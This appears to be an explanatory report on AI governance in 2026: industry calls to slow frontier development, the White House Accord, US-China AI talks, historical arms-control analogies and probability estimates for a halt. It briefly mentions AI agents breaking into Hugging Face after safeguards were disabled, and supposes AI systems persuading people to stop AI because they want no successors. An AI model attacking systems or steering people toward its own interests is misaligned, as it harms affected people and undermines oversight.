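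Other companies' leaders responded quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a private model can still help its developer build the next one. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

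AI companies also cooperated in some practical ways. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also come close to a deal to test each other's models (The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*). Such work may build trust, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

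President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI, wins. If he believes that, he has little reason to help companies slow down, though they would need federal support for both an exemption from competition law and a binding limit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies agreed that each should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify safety, submit to an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

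According to AI Central's critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage*, every signatory already had such controls. The Accord has 308 words, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. AI Central argues that the Accord is valuable to the companies because of a line suggesting that governments may later turn these measures into law. The companies would then have written the rules themselves and already be complying, while smaller developers would have to start from nothing.

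Unlike in the summer pauses, the leading American companies accepted the same terms in the Accord, but those terms required them to give up little and nobody can enforce them. Chinese developers were not part of it. The Accord might still make later cooperation easier, because an external auditor could eventually check a speed limit in addition to a company's internal controls. However, the Accord contains no speed limit, and the companies accepted less than several of them had publicly asked for that month.

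### From October to early December 2026

The companies kept launching products. In early October, Anthropic made a new small model generally available, OpenAI extended its GPT-6 service, and Google announced a workplace agent. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These launches are consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, since he never asked companies to stop releasing models, but they are no evidence of a common limit.

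Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice. On 30 November, eleven days after it listed its shares, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic had also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

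This is stronger evidence than the summer pauses, because Anthropic acted before an accident rather than after one. It had dropped its formal pledge to pause in February, which shows that a company can hold back without a pledge. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay, and the company can end the delay whenever it likes. Anthropic also did not make the delay conditional on its rivals' actions, so they could use the six weeks to catch up.

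Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at AI companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. The law would also forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A regulator would set the thresholds and could block the release of a dangerous model. Such a law would place real burdens on all the American frontier developers at once, without requiring them to make an agreement that might be illegal. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that everything would then depend on the regulator, and that Amodei, who says much about aligning AI, doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it.

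Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had protected against the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. They want the whole industry to adopt common rules, because otherwise a cautious company would lose to a careless one. But UA.News notes that they don't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that the industry needs a limit but have not agreed on how to measure it or who should enforce it.

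## What past agreements between states show about feasibility

A US law can slow every American developer, but only an agreement between states can also bind their Chinese rivals. States have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before, with uneven results. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The table compares these four with a halt to frontier AI.

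| Agreement | Essential parties | Gain from defecting | Verification | From alarm to signature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States, Soviet Union | Very large | Hard without foreign staff on site | Never signed | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| NPT | Two superpowers and about 20 states able to build a bomb | Large for a few | Moderate | 10 years | Three more nuclear states since 1968 |
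| Biological Weapons Convention | United States, Soviet Union | Small in American eyes, large in Soviet eyes | Very hard, and none agreed | 4 years | Massive secret Soviet violation |
| Montreal Protocol | A handful of producers | Small | Easy | 13 years | Nearly full compliance |
| Halt to frontier AI | United States, China, later everyone with many chips | Very large, unless racing looks suicidal | Moderate for data centres, very hard for research | No negotiations yet | None |

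How long each agreement took depends on when one thinks the alarm was raised. The table starts the NPT at Ireland's first proposal at the United Nations, the Biological Weapons Convention at a British proposal, and the Montreal Protocol at the first scientific warning. The NPT took 23 years if counted from Hiroshima, and the Montreal Protocol took 28 months if counted from the discovery of the ozone hole.

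### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone could not control atomic energy. Making reactor fuel involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a country's intentions. The advisers therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any country caught running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to be doing.

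The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added that no country could veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterward. It also insisted on keeping its veto because it expected America's friends to outvote it. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued until 1948 without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

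Each side had asked the other to go first, which is the exposure problem in Askell and colleagues' list of factors. Better drafting might have reduced this problem, but Stalin probably would not have accepted any plan that left only the Americans knowing how to build a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and he had spies inside the American programme.

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's survival, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also think secrecy is likely to do harm. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, and hardly anyone in its own government knew the number, so few people could judge what it would be giving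 up.

The veto is still a problem for anyone drafting an AI treaty. The Baruch Plan removed it, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for a halt keeps the veto, making it easier for states to sign but weakening inspections.

In other ways AI is an easier case. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so nobody has to hand one over, and an agreement now would freeze a modest gap between rivals instead of a monopoly. If governments came to believe that a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, might not do what its owner wanted, they would also have a selfish reason for restraint that Stalin lacked.

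The failure to keep uranium from the Soviets is a warning for people who rely on controlling chips. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore and thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. They found ore in Central Europe and Central Asia and built one in four. The argument that AI is easier to govern because so few companies can make advanced chips is stronger than Groves' argument, because a state can't find a chip factory in the ground as it can find ore. But it also depends on how fast a determined state can find a way around the controls.

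American officials disagree in public about China's ability to make its own advanced chips. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying China is "probably many years behind". President Trump was more concerned, saying that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Both could be right, since China could be behind now and still catch up later.

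Export controls could undermine a treaty, because every restriction gives China another reason to build a chip industry that foreigners cannot monitor. The concentration of the chip supply is most useful for an agreement while that concentration lasts, and using it to win the AI race may end it sooner.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There were nine by 2006, when North Korea tested its first bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one reason the number stayed lower. Many countries that could have built a bomb were under the protection of a superpower, and bombs are expensive. Still, the treaty is the best evidence that states can limit the spread of a dangerous technology for decades.

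Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament, without a deadline.

Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first checked mainly what governments declared. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme partly at sites the inspectors were already visiting, and the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb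 in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, inspectors can count them, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. The Iraqi case suggests that counting declared chips would not be enough, so the draft for a halt also relies on interviews, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. But while every new bomb needs more uranium, anyone who steals a trained model can copy it with almost no effort, although running it still takes chips.

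A larger difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union did not restrain themselves. They drafted the NPT together because neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to have the bomb. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. The equivalent for AI would be a deal in which the United States and China stop everyone else from training frontier models but keep racing each other. Such a deal might well be achievable, and it would reduce the number of racers, which usually makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it would leave the most dangerous competition untouched. The NPT's success is therefore good evidence that two leading states that had agreed to a halt could enforce it on outsiders, but very weak evidence that they would agree to one.

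### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in November 1969. They were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, but a poorer country might be able to afford them, so the United States was better off if nobody had them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

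The Soviet Union had helped negotiate the convention, but it expanded its own programme at about the time it signed. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear in the West only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

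The Soviet Union, one of the two essential parties, cheated on a huge scale for almost twenty years, and even a fatal accident did not expose it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their old sites in 1991. He had an obvious motive to say so. But if other Soviet officials shared that belief, inspections might have helped by reassuring the Soviet Union as well as by catching it, because a state in a stag hunt has reason to cheat if it mistakenly thinks its rival is cheating.

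Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug industry and biodefence work without reliably detecting violations. AI companies could raise nearly the same objection.

How much of this applies to AI depends on what an agreement forbids. Large training runs are hard to hide, so in ease of verification a cap on training is closer to the NPT than to the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban on research into better algorithms would be harder to verify than a ban on biological weapons, because a weapons programme at least has to grow and store germs in quantity.

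The draft for a halt contains both kinds of rule. Its research limits could therefore fail for years before anybody noticed, and the first sign might be a small cluster of chips producing a model that should have required a large cluster. Advocates can take one consolation from the convention, since the Soviet Union hid its programme instead of leaving the treaty. It evidently wanted to avoid being known as a violator, though not enough to give up the programme.

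### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had tightened the limits to require rich countries to stop almost all CFC production by 1996. Every state has since joined the protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

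Supporters of an AI agreement can fairly point out that governments acted before they had proof. They began with limits that were too weak and tightened them as the science and the substitutes improved. Members restricted trade with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and rich countries paid poorer ones to comply. Scher and colleagues' draft similarly denies chips to non-parties, and a guaranteed share in the benefits of AI would be a version of the payments to poorer countries.

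The payoffs were very different, though. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports official American estimates from the time that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. If every country complied, the benefit to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would be about $3.6 trillion. If the United States cut its CFC use alone, the benefit would still be about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, the United States did best to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, states are in the same situation only when they count a catastrophe as about nine times as bad as winning is good.

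The companies had little to lose either. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Frontier AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors have just bought new Anthropic shares expecting that business to grow. Nobody has a safe substitute for general-purpose AI. Governments also expect military and economic power from AI, which they did not expect from CFCs.

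This is the strongest reason to think that AI's commercial value makes it harder to govern. It applies less to some agreements, such as a cap on new training, under which companies could keep selling the models they have and would no longer have to spend so heavily on training the next one. Some might make more money for a while, but companies' share prices depend on models they have yet to build.

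Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was also unusually easy to check, since anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later others used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. A satellite can likewise detect that a data centre is running hot, but a foreign government can't find out what its chips are computing by sampling the air.

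### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments can deal with a dangerous technology together in three different ways: they can talk about it, set up a crisis channel to warn or reassure each other when something goes wrong, or accept a binding limit that forbids something at least one of them would otherwise do. By early December 2026, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI and had promised a crisis channel, but they had no binding limit.

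The first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails during the talks. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents.

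The two governments described this differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with its next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text did not use it.

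"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not superintelligence in the usual sense, so the American name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is. The difference in wording does no harm as long as the two sides are only exchanging views, but to agree on a limit they would need a shared definition of what they were limiting.

The US-China communication channel for AI incidents is still mostly an intention. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that it has no start date, and that the governments have not said which incidents it would be used for or what they would tell each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the Washington summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

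In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several experts described what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, and would want both leaders to be told quickly about anything that touched nuclear command systems.

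A working channel would be valuable even if the race continued, since it could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agent for an attack. It would also require little of either side. Each government would have some reason to stay silent about an incident, because admitting it reveals a weakness and the other government often wouldn't know about an accident that stayed inside the country's borders, but neither country would fall behind in AI by using the channel.

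### The November meetings

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while continuing to compete. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go a little further than exchanging views, and could help if the two countries ever had to agree on which models were dangerous.

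Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ called this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin.

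Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the words quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), people should be involved in "any military decisions", and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These standards differ, since the second would allow a good deal of autonomy in minor actions.

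The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and the foreign ministry's report mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than that decision but is equally hard to check. Even a strict version would restrict only military use of AI, so companies could still build it as fast as they liked.

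The governments set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December no public account seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the session took place or produced anything. A quiet technical meeting would not be a bad sign, since the first round also attracted little attention until it was over.

### From a hotline to limits

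In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a hotline, and it was working by the end of August. If one counts from the attack on Hugging Face in July, the AI channel was announced more quickly, in September, but it still has to be built.

In August 1963, the same summer they agreed to set up the hotline, the two superpowers accepted a modest limit by signing a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Limits on their main weapons took much longer. In 1972 they capped their long-range missile launchers and gave up nearly all defences against missiles, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. These agreements are better precedents than the NPT for self-restraint by the countries leading in AI, because both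 leading powers gave up something they could have built. The limit on missile defences lasted thirty years, but it was a fairly small sacrifice because the defences of the time did not work well.

The Soviet stock of warheads roughly tripled in the nine years between the hotline and the first caps, so a crisis channel can exist alongside an arms race for a long time. The hotline may have helped make the later treaties possible, but so did the spy satellites that let each side count the other's missiles, and a rough equality that gave neither much hope of winning.

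The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. He told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support (VOA). His view was reasonable in September. Trump's promise of joint guardrails two months later suggests there may be slightly more room for cooperation than McGuire thought, but the promise had no content, so it doesn't show he was wrong.

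China's record with crisis channels is also discouraging. In 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information. Engineers who already knew each other might be more willing to answer than a minister who feared looking weak. That is a reason to hold the technical talks regularly, even when they produce nothing to announce.

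The AI talks also depend on the rest of the US-China relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the strains. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a quarrel over soybeans or tariffs could interrupt it. The link could also help, because a government that wants a concession on AI can offer something on trade in return.

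## How the chance of cooperation has been estimated

Past treaties show what makes an agreement easier or harder, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability of anything as demanding as extreme cooperation on AI. People have estimated it by betting in a prediction market, breaking the question into smaller ones, or simply stating their judgement. Most of their published figures lie between 3% and 20%, but few of these are estimates of the same thing, so the range doesn't show that people roughly agree.

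### A market in good outcomes

On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, the price of an answer is the traders' joint estimate of its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt, created a market there called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which traders bet on what the reason will be. "Okay" is a high standard. The outcome must have at least 20% of the value of the best achievable future, and people now alive must not die or suffer another awful fate.

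In a copy of the market from March 2026, three of the answers involve cooperation or come close to it.

| Answer | Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | Humanity coordinates worldwide to prevent powerful AGI until it has found another way to safety, such as enhancing human intelligence | 7% |
| B | A tremendous effort delays AI for long enough that people solve alignment first | 5% |
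| O | Early AI makes civilisation much saner and better at coordinating, so that people can solve alignment or slow down | 5% |

Only answer A clearly describes extreme cooperation. Under answer B, either the parties to a treaty or a single country with a long lead could delay AI. Answer O could come true without any agreement, if wiser institutions solved alignment faster. Traders therefore attributed between 7% and 17% of okay outcomes to cooperation, depending on which answers one counts.

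Traders put much more probability on alignment being manageable than on extreme cooperation. The three most popular answers were that a simple way of training an AI to be kind works (17%), that ordinary alignment methods succeed before competitors catch up with the leading developers (15%), and that AI systems do the alignment research for us (13%). If these prices are about right, most okay outcomes will happen without extreme cooperation. Advocates of a halt could accept that and still think acceptable safety requires one, because if okay outcomes are rare and cooperation is even rarer, most okay outcomes will be due to luck.

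The market's probabilities are also rough, so a difference between 5% and 7% means little. Traders lose no real money by being wrong, the answer may not be known for decades, and the traders probably already have strong views about AI. One of the listed answers is a joke, and it stood at 3%.

### From a share of good outcomes to a probability

Each price in this market is a conditional probability, written P(A|B), the probability of A given B. The 7% for answer A is the chance that worldwide coordination will turn out to be the reason, given that the outcome is okay. It is not the chance that worldwide coordination will happen. To get from one to the other, one needs two more numbers:

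P(cooperation) = P(cooperation is the reason | okay) × P(okay) ÷ P(okay because of cooperation | cooperation)

Suppose answers A and B both count as cooperation, so that cooperation accounts for 12% of okay outcomes. If the probability of an okay outcome is 50%, then 6% of all possible futures are okay because of cooperation. If cooperation leads to an okay outcome 80% of the time, the probability of cooperation is 6% / 80%, or 7.5%. Only the 12% comes from the market. The other two numbers are invented, and the table shows how much they affect the result.

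| Answers counted | Share of okay outcomes | Okay 50%, cooperation works 80% of the time | Okay 20%, works 80% | Okay 50%, works 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| A and B | 12% | 7.5% | 3% | 15% |
| A, B and O | 17% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 21% |

Given the same prices, someone who is pessimistic about AI should think cooperation less likely. Someone who thinks cooperation often fails should think it more likely, because people would have to attempt it often for it to account for a given share of okay outcomes.

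The probability of an okay outcome has to take everything into account, including the chance of cooperation. Some people state their probability of doom on the assumption that governments make no special effort to prevent it, which leaves out the chance that governments cooperate. An okay outcome also requires more than survival. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They may have thought an okay outcome less than 75% likely, since humanity could survive and stay in control but achieve less than a fifth of what it might have.

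Cooperation can also happen without being named as the reason for a good outcome. If the United States and China slowed down for three years and alignment then proved easy, whoever settled the market might well name easy alignment instead. The last number in the formula is therefore lower than the chance that things go well after cooperation, so the true probability of cooperation is higher than a conversion that ignores this difference would suggest.

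### Survival stories

Another method is to list the ways in which humanity could come through and estimate each in turn. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
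4. Oversight: some powerful AI would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect it and disable it.

They treat these as four layers of protection and assume that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. To find the probability of that, they multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on to the fourth. Because each chance is conditional on the earlier failures, the method does not require the layers to be independent.

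The numbers in the paper represent the views of imaginary people with different outlooks, not the philosophers' own estimates. In the table, the probability of a ban is conditional on there being no technical barrier. The chance that a ban saves humanity is that probability multiplied by the chance that no such barrier exists.

| Outlook | Technical barrier | Ban, if there is no barrier | A ban saves humanity | Humanity is destroyed |
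|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 9% | 66% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 28.5% | 48% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 9% | 0.01% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist both give a 9% chance to being saved by a ban. The pessimist thinks humanity is unlikely to manage one, while the optimist thinks humanity would almost certainly manage one but probably won't need to. A bare figure of 9% would hide this disagreement completely. (The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and puts the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%.)

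A ban also has to last a very long time to count. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, so a ten-year halt that ended with an aligned superintelligence would count as alignment in their scheme, even if nobody could have solved alignment without the halt. Someone could therefore think such a halt quite likely and a cultural plateau almost impossible. Their ban might cover only systems beyond today's, all machine learning, or, in the extreme case, programming languages. The mildest version would be the easiest to accept, but deciding exactly which systems it covered would be harder than for the broader bans.

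### Routes to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues think a ban requires the people in charge to be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, to conclude that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to be able to coordinate. As evidence that the first requirement was not met, they quote an interview in which Dario Amodei said there was no emergency yet, only a line on a graph that he and a few others believed in. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, so at least one of the people they had in mind has changed his view. The other two requirements look about as hard to meet as before, and Cappelen and colleagues say both will get harder as people come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives.

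They see three ways humanity might get there. Governments might conclude on reflection that they should ban AI, as they eventually did with slavery, though rulers might also ban it for the selfish reason that it threatened their own position. AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps because the systems did not want more capable successors. Or accidents might frighten everyone into stopping and give governments an obvious thing to ban.

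The chance that an accident will bring about a ban depends on the accident's size. Small accidents are likely but change few minds, while an accident large enough to convince everybody is unlikely and might leave no survivors. As an illustration, suppose a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of leading to a ban. Suppose those chances are 30% and 10% for a serious accident, and 5% and 50% for a disastrous one. The serious accident then adds the most to the chance of a ban, at 3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the disastrous one and 0.9 for the small one.

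Factors other than size also affect whether an accident leads to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban is more likely if AI was clearly responsible and if no simple correction would have prevented the accident. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met the first condition but did not clearly meet the second, because anyone who wanted to continue developing AI could blame the disabled safeguards. The short pauses that followed are consistent with this account, but a single case is weak evidence.

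Other technologies give mixed evidence on whether accidents lead people to give a technology up. The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of the passenger airship, and accidents at nuclear power stations made new ones much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Airships were easier to give up than AI would be, because aeroplanes were about to replace them, and no accident has yet stopped humanity from using a technology for a thousand years.

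Cappelen and colleagues conclude from this that if bans come from accidents, safety work that prevents accidents also makes a ban less likely. They stop short of saying that anyone should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident avoids its harm, and any single accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend preparing to make use of accidents that happen anyway.

### Can humanity choose at all?

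In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks more broadly whether people will choose how the world develops or competition will determine it. He calls the latter an evolutionary future and gives the example of the rise of farming, whose result almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were worse nourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they won the fights over land.

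Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of three things: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a technology of defence so good that people can safely ignore their competitors. If one of them really is necessary, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the others)

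Assadi gives no numbers. If the chance of a world government were 10%, the chance of strong coordination without one 20%, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage without either 20%, the chance that competition decides the outcome would be at least 58%. Assadi applies the formula to futures in which humanity has avoided extinction and takeover by AI. If extinction and takeover had a combined chance of 25%, the figure would fall to 43%.

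Getting the lower bound below 1% would require about 78% confidence in each of the three, and for the later ones that confidence would have to hold even if the earlier ones failed. Assadi argues that ruling out competition therefore takes a set of very confident beliefs. He doesn't claim that competition will win.

The coordination he has in mind is broader than a halt to AI, because it would have to hold back competition in general, but it could come centuries from now, after technology had made promises easier to enforce or people's values had grown closer together. He suggests, for instance, that many apparent clashes of values are really disagreements about facts, which better evidence could settle. The disagreement over the danger of AI may well be one of these. But a person could be optimistic about coordination in the long run and still give a treaty in the next ten years almost no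 chance.

### Does multiplying many steps force a low answer?

Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He explains on his market's page that one can make any outcome look very improbable by breaking it into a long list of supposedly necessary steps and asking people for the probability of each. In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, on the assumption that Trump would have to get past six obstacles with about a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived the first four obstacles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50%. Trump won the nomination, though a single result can't prove that 2% was wrong.

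Estimates of cooperation are open to the same mistake. If each of Cappelen and colleagues' three requirements for a ban is given a 30% chance, multiplying them gives 2.7%. But leaders convinced that AI was extremely dangerous would probably also conclude that the danger outweighed the benefits, say with a chance of 80%. If they all reached that conclusion, coordinating would be easier too, say 50%. The chance of a ban would then be 12%, more than four times as high, with the first requirement still at 30%. It would be higher still if a ban could come about without one of these steps, for example if rulers who care only about keeping power imposed it.

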